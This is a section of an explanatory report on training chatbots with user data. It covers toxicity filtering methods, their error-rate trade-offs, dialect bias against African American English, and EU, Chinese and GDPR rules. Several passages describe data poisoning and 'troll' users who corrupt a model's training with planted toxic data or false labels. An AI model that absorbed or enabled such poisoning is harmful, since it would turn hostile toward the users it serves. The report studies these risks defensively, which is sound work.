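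Users' reactions could create another kind of loop. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues consider a model that serves one group badly, so people in that group use it less. The developer then collects fewer of their queries, and the next model has less data on what they need. Removing AI text from web pages wouldn't prevent this, because the loop doesn't depend on anyone posting biased answers.

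Outsiders can't easily detect either kind of loop, because companies don't publish how much of their training data is model output or which models wrote it. A developer could train two models the same way, except for leaving pages that a detector flags as AI-written out of one model's training data, and then compare their answers to requests that differ only in the user's name. Repeating the comparison with each new generation of models would show whether the gap between the two models' answers was growing.

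## Filtering user data: side effects and legal rules

Developers could avoid much of the harm described in earlier sections by never training on user data, but they would lose the everyday language and new topics that make the data useful. Most filter it instead. A filter has to infer what someone meant from the words alone, and it misclassifies text from some groups more often than from others.

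### Ways to handle toxic data

The simplest option is to drop toxic messages. This takes little enough compute to be practical for pretraining, and it removed most of the damage in Weeks and colleagues' retraining experiments. But it also removes hostile messages that got a good answer, and the 4chan experiment suggests that a model can be easier to detoxify if it was trained on some toxic text.

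A developer can also remove everything written by a persistently hostile user, including messages that look harmless on their own. This requires knowing which account wrote each message, and text from many web pages doesn't include that information.

Rewriting keeps the hostile message and changes the reply. It worked far better than deletion in Cheruvu and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, but it only applies to conversations, since other text has no reply to change.

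Labeling keeps toxic text in the training data but marks it as toxic, so the model can learn to distinguish it from other text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), a survey of 55 technical reports on language models, found that Llama 3's developers detect toxic text in pretraining data without removing it, and use that information at a later stage.

The last option is to leave the data alone and filter only the output. A second program scores each reply and blocks the bad ones, or the model writes several replies and the program picks the least toxic. This filter is quick to change but has to run on every reply. It also misses bias that only paired tests reveal.

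All five choices usually rely on a classifier to decide what is toxic. Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) reports that companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective API to help evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. If Perspective misjudges a dialect, the same mistake can affect both the evaluation and the training data.

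### The cost of catching the toxic 2%

Suppose a company has 100,000 messages and wants to remove the 2,000 (2%) that are toxic and keep the other 98,000. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) provides realistic error rates that can be used in this example. It tested three filters on 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless requests to image generators. In standard American English, NSFW-T caught 71.6% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless ones. LatentGuard caught 37.3% and wrongly flagged 3.8%, while OpenAI's moderation tool caught 30.0% and wrongly flagged 0.2%.

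| Filter | Toxic messages caught | Toxic messages missed | Harmless messages removed | Toxic share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 1,432 | 568 | 15,268 | 0.7% |
| LatentGuard | 745 | 1,255 | 3,714 | 1.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 600 | 1,400 | 206 | 1.4% |

Harmless messages outnumber toxic ones by 49 to 1, so small differences in the false-alarm rate matter a lot:

harmless messages removed per toxic message caught = 49 × false-alarm rate ÷ share of toxic messages caught

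NSFW-T removes about 11 harmless messages for each toxic one it catches, while OpenAI's tool removes about one for every three. Switching from OpenAI's tool to NSFW-T would catch 832 more toxic messages but remove 15,062 more harmless ones, or about 18 for each extra toxic message caught. Changing the score at which a single classifier flags a message involves a similar trade-off.

These rates come from requests for pictures and would be different for chats. Filters usually don't remove harmless messages at random. If they did, a company with plenty of data might accept losing 15% of them.

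### Earlier filters and African American English

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, used by many but not all Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labeled. One classifier marked 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in White-aligned English, the variety associated with White Americans. Perspective API had a similar problem at the time, giving "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless.

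Part of the bias came from the people who labeled the tweets. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked crowdworkers, about three-quarters of whom were White, whether AAE tweets could offend anyone. Without further information, the workers answered yes 42.5% of the time. The rate fell to 33.1% when they were told the tweet's dialect and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race.

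Word lists can be even cruder. The makers of C4, the web collection that served as clean data in the 4chan experiment, had deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant for a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version that skipped this step:

| Most likely variety of English | Pages removed by the word list |
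|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

Only about 31% of the removed pages belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including some about same-sex marriage.

Toxicity classifiers can also make a model worse at handling a dialect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods of reducing toxicity to GPT-2. They measured the effect of three of them with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text:

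perplexity = exp[−average of log P(token | earlier tokens)]

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens each time. One method, which steers the model's internal activity with a toxicity classifier, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The bias grew with the strength of the treatment. Before treatment with a second method, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English (AAE) as on White-aligned English. At the method's strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

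The fourth method filtered only the output, choosing the least toxic of ten continuations. This leaves the model's weights and perplexity unchanged, but human raters found that all four methods made the text drift off topic more when the prompt was in AAE. Xu and colleagues blame the labeled data behind all four methods, in which AAE and the names of minorities are too often labeled toxic, so moving the filter from the training data to the output doesn't remove the bias.

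### Whether recent classifiers still show the gap

These three studies used classifiers and models that are now old. More recent work still finds gaps, but they vary in size and direction.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automatic filters for pretraining data and found that 13 were more likely to remove AAE pages than White-aligned ones. A program chose the pages, however, which weakens the result. When three native AAE speakers read C4 pages that the program had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the other pages it chose were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which a quality filter should probably remove.

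Sap's and Dodge's teams used the same program to identify dialects, so its errors could affect both teams' figures. Sap's result is better supported, because the program was designed for tweets and because the classifiers were also 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author identified as African American.

Filters also leave behind some poor examples of AAE. In the filtered version of C4, annotators thought 51% of the texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. A model could learn a caricature of AAE from such texts even though none of them is toxic.

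The bias can be small in absolute terms. Stranisci and Hardmeier searched web pages for the names of 10.8 million people and applied several filters. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, while Perspective API removed 0.13% and 0.11%, respectively. Pornographic actors were the largest group among the Western women whose mentions were removed, so part of the gap may come from material the developer wanted to exclude.

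Quality filters, by contrast, removed more mentions of men than of women, but they were poor at finding toxic text. One filter modeled on pages linked from Reddit removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful.

Kim and colleagues provide the clearest recent comparison of dialects because they gave each filter the same requests in different varieties of English. NSFW-T's false-alarm rate was 15.6% in standard American English, 32.4% in AAE and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's tool rarely censored AAE speakers by mistake, but it was slightly more likely to miss harmful requests in their dialect. It caught 30.0% of harmful requests in standard American English, 26.9% in AAE and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

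GPT-5.4 translated the requests, so they may not sound like real speakers. Random typing errors of similar size didn't produce the same results. Retraining NSFW-T's type of classifier on equal amounts of each variety removed the gap, which suggests that unbalanced training data was the main cause. However, real examples of minority dialects are scarce.

Commercial moderation services also react to words for groups. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five of these services. All five missed too much hate speech that contained no slurs, and flagged too many replies that opposed hate or used a slur in a friendly way. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the other three.

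Filters work less well in languages other than English. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems, including two current multilingual moderation models, in 11 languages. The test cases included similar words used with hateful and harmless intent. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was reliably worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet, so the gap between languages was wider for these systems.

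It is less certain how much of this bias ends up in today's chatbots. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models with 14 to 70 billion weights tended to continue AAE text in standard English. Filtered training data could be one reason, but the study didn't test that. Safety training may sometimes help. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safeguards answered AAE questions with even simpler explanations than the normal version did. But the comparison used only AAE questions, so the version without safeguards may also give simpler answers to other questions.

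If filters leave little African American English (AAE) in the training data, the hostile examples that get through could influence the model more. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) found that a small amount of planted toxic data made Llama models significantly more toxic in response to AAE, while their responses to standard English changed comparatively little. This resembles the effect of rare phrases in pretraining.

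### Judging users by their whole record

A single message is often hard to judge, but someone who wants to corrupt a chatbot will probably send more than one. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a developer could use these repeated messages to identify and ignore "trolls", their word for users who give bad feedback.

In their main experiment, users labeled messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learned from about 200 of these labels. Half the users were honest. The standard trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. To find suspicious labels, the researchers trained models on part of the data and compared the models' predictions with the users' labels in the rest. They could then drop the labels that disagreed with the predictions, the users with too many disagreements, or both.

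The table shows the final classifier's error rate. "Gaslight" trolls sent only subtle toxic messages and labeled them safe.

| Method | No trolls | Standard trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove trolls' data with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

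Dropping both users and messages worked best against standard trolls. Dropping only users did worse than dropping only messages, because even these trolls labeled correctly 20% of the time, and dropping them discarded their correct labels too.

A user's record helps less when the user is only sometimes hostile. In another test, the trolls labeled carelessly, and about 40% of their labels were wrong. Removing both users and messages gave an error rate of 8%, the same as removing messages alone.

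Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which gives each message a trust score:

score = α × trust in this message + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other messages

Suppose α is 0.5 and a hostile message has a trust of 0.3. If the sender is a regular troll with an average of 0.2, the message scores 0.25. If the sender is usually polite and has an average of 0.9, the same message scores 0.6 and may stay in the training set. An attacker could exploit this by being polite most of the time.

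None of the methods worked better than ordinary training against gaslight trolls, and most worked much worse. The classifier had no correctly labeled examples of such subtle messages to learn from. Real attackers could easily behave like gaslight trolls.

The researchers also tried the softer method on 527 messages sent to BlenderBot 3, and it identified bad messages better than judging each one separately. Crowdworkers rated 31% of users' messages in this dataset as poor. They considered 42% of those, or about 13% of all the messages, rude or inappropriate. This suggests that hostile input was common in at least one public chatbot.

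Judging whole users rather than single messages could also magnify a dialect bias, though the study didn't test this. Suppose a company uses NSFW-T to flag messages and drops anyone with at least five of ten flagged. If errors are independent, a polite user has a 1% chance of being dropped when writing in standard American English and a 19% chance when writing in AAE. That is more than a 16-fold difference, even though the rate of false alarms per message differs only twofold.

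### EU rules on feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Providers of these systems must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. The article also requires protection against deliberately poisoned training data where appropriate.

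Article 15 is meant for cases like a tool that ranks job applicants and learns from which ones recruiters interview. If the tool ranks men higher, recruiters will interview more men, and the new data will seem to confirm the ranking.

The rule is not yet in force for such tools. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses covered. The start date for high-risk AI built into products is August 2, 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

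Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, and an ordinary consumer chatbot isn't high-risk just because it learns from its users, so the article would not normally cover a new chatbot like Tay. It sets no numerical limit on bias, and it is not aimed at feedback loops across the open web. It is unclear how it would apply to a system that doesn't learn while in use but is replaced by a retrained version every few months.

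According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the EU's AI Act has, since December 2, 2026, banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. This could cover some of the edits that people requested from Grok, though perhaps not every change to a more revealing outfit. The ban restricts what a system produces, regardless of what data the developer used.

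### China's 5% limit

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025, sets a numerical limit on harmful training data. Before collecting data from a source, a developer must check a sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is unlawful or harmful, the developer should not collect it. The developer checks the data again after collection, using the same limit. Under a 2024 technical document that preceded the standard, human reviewers must also examine at least 4,000 random items from the whole training set, and at least 96% of those items must be acceptable.

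The standard treats users' messages as a separate source. A company that trains on them needs a record of the users' authorization. It must also tell users clearly that it collects their input for training and give them a convenient way to opt out. Under the 2024 document, a settings option for opting out must be no more than four clicks from the main screen.

The 5% limit covers a much wider range of content than toxicity as defined here, including incitement to discrimination and political material that the Chinese state prohibits. Whether a dataset meets the limit also depends on how its content is classified. If the limit applied only to toxicity, WildChat's user messages would pass if both classifiers had to flag a message for it to count as toxic (3.7%), but fail if one was enough (10.5%).

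A source that passes could still do harm, since contaminating 1% of conversations was enough to make a small chatbot much more hostile to hostile users. The limit also misses bias spread across thousands of polite texts. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use its requirements when they assess services before release. It is meant for services offered to the public in China, not for a company's internal research.

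### Consent and data protection

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs one of six legal bases to train on personal data. One is consent, which must be freely given, specific and informed, and which people can withdraw at any time. Another is the company's legitimate interests, which Meta relied on for public posts. This basis applies only if people's rights don't outweigh those interests, and people have a right to object. Information about someone's health, religion, ethnicity, politics or sexuality has stronger protection, and using it usually requires explicit consent or another specific exception.

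China's Personal Information Protection Law doesn't include legitimate interests as a general legal basis for processing personal data, so companies there depend more on consent. South Korea's decision on the chatbot Iruda shows that vague terms of service may not be enough for valid consent.

These laws protect the people the data describes, but they don't limit toxicity or stereotypes in the data. A user can validly consent to training on their abusive messages, and truly anonymous text falls outside the GDPR even if it is abusive.

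Data protection can also make a filter's bias harder to detect. To check whether a filter removes more messages from one ethnic group, a developer needs to know or estimate the writers' ethnicity, which is sensitive information. The Digital Omnibus eases this problem by extending the legal basis for some data processing meant to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But a developer still has to choose to look for dialect bias and have enough examples of each dialect to measure it.
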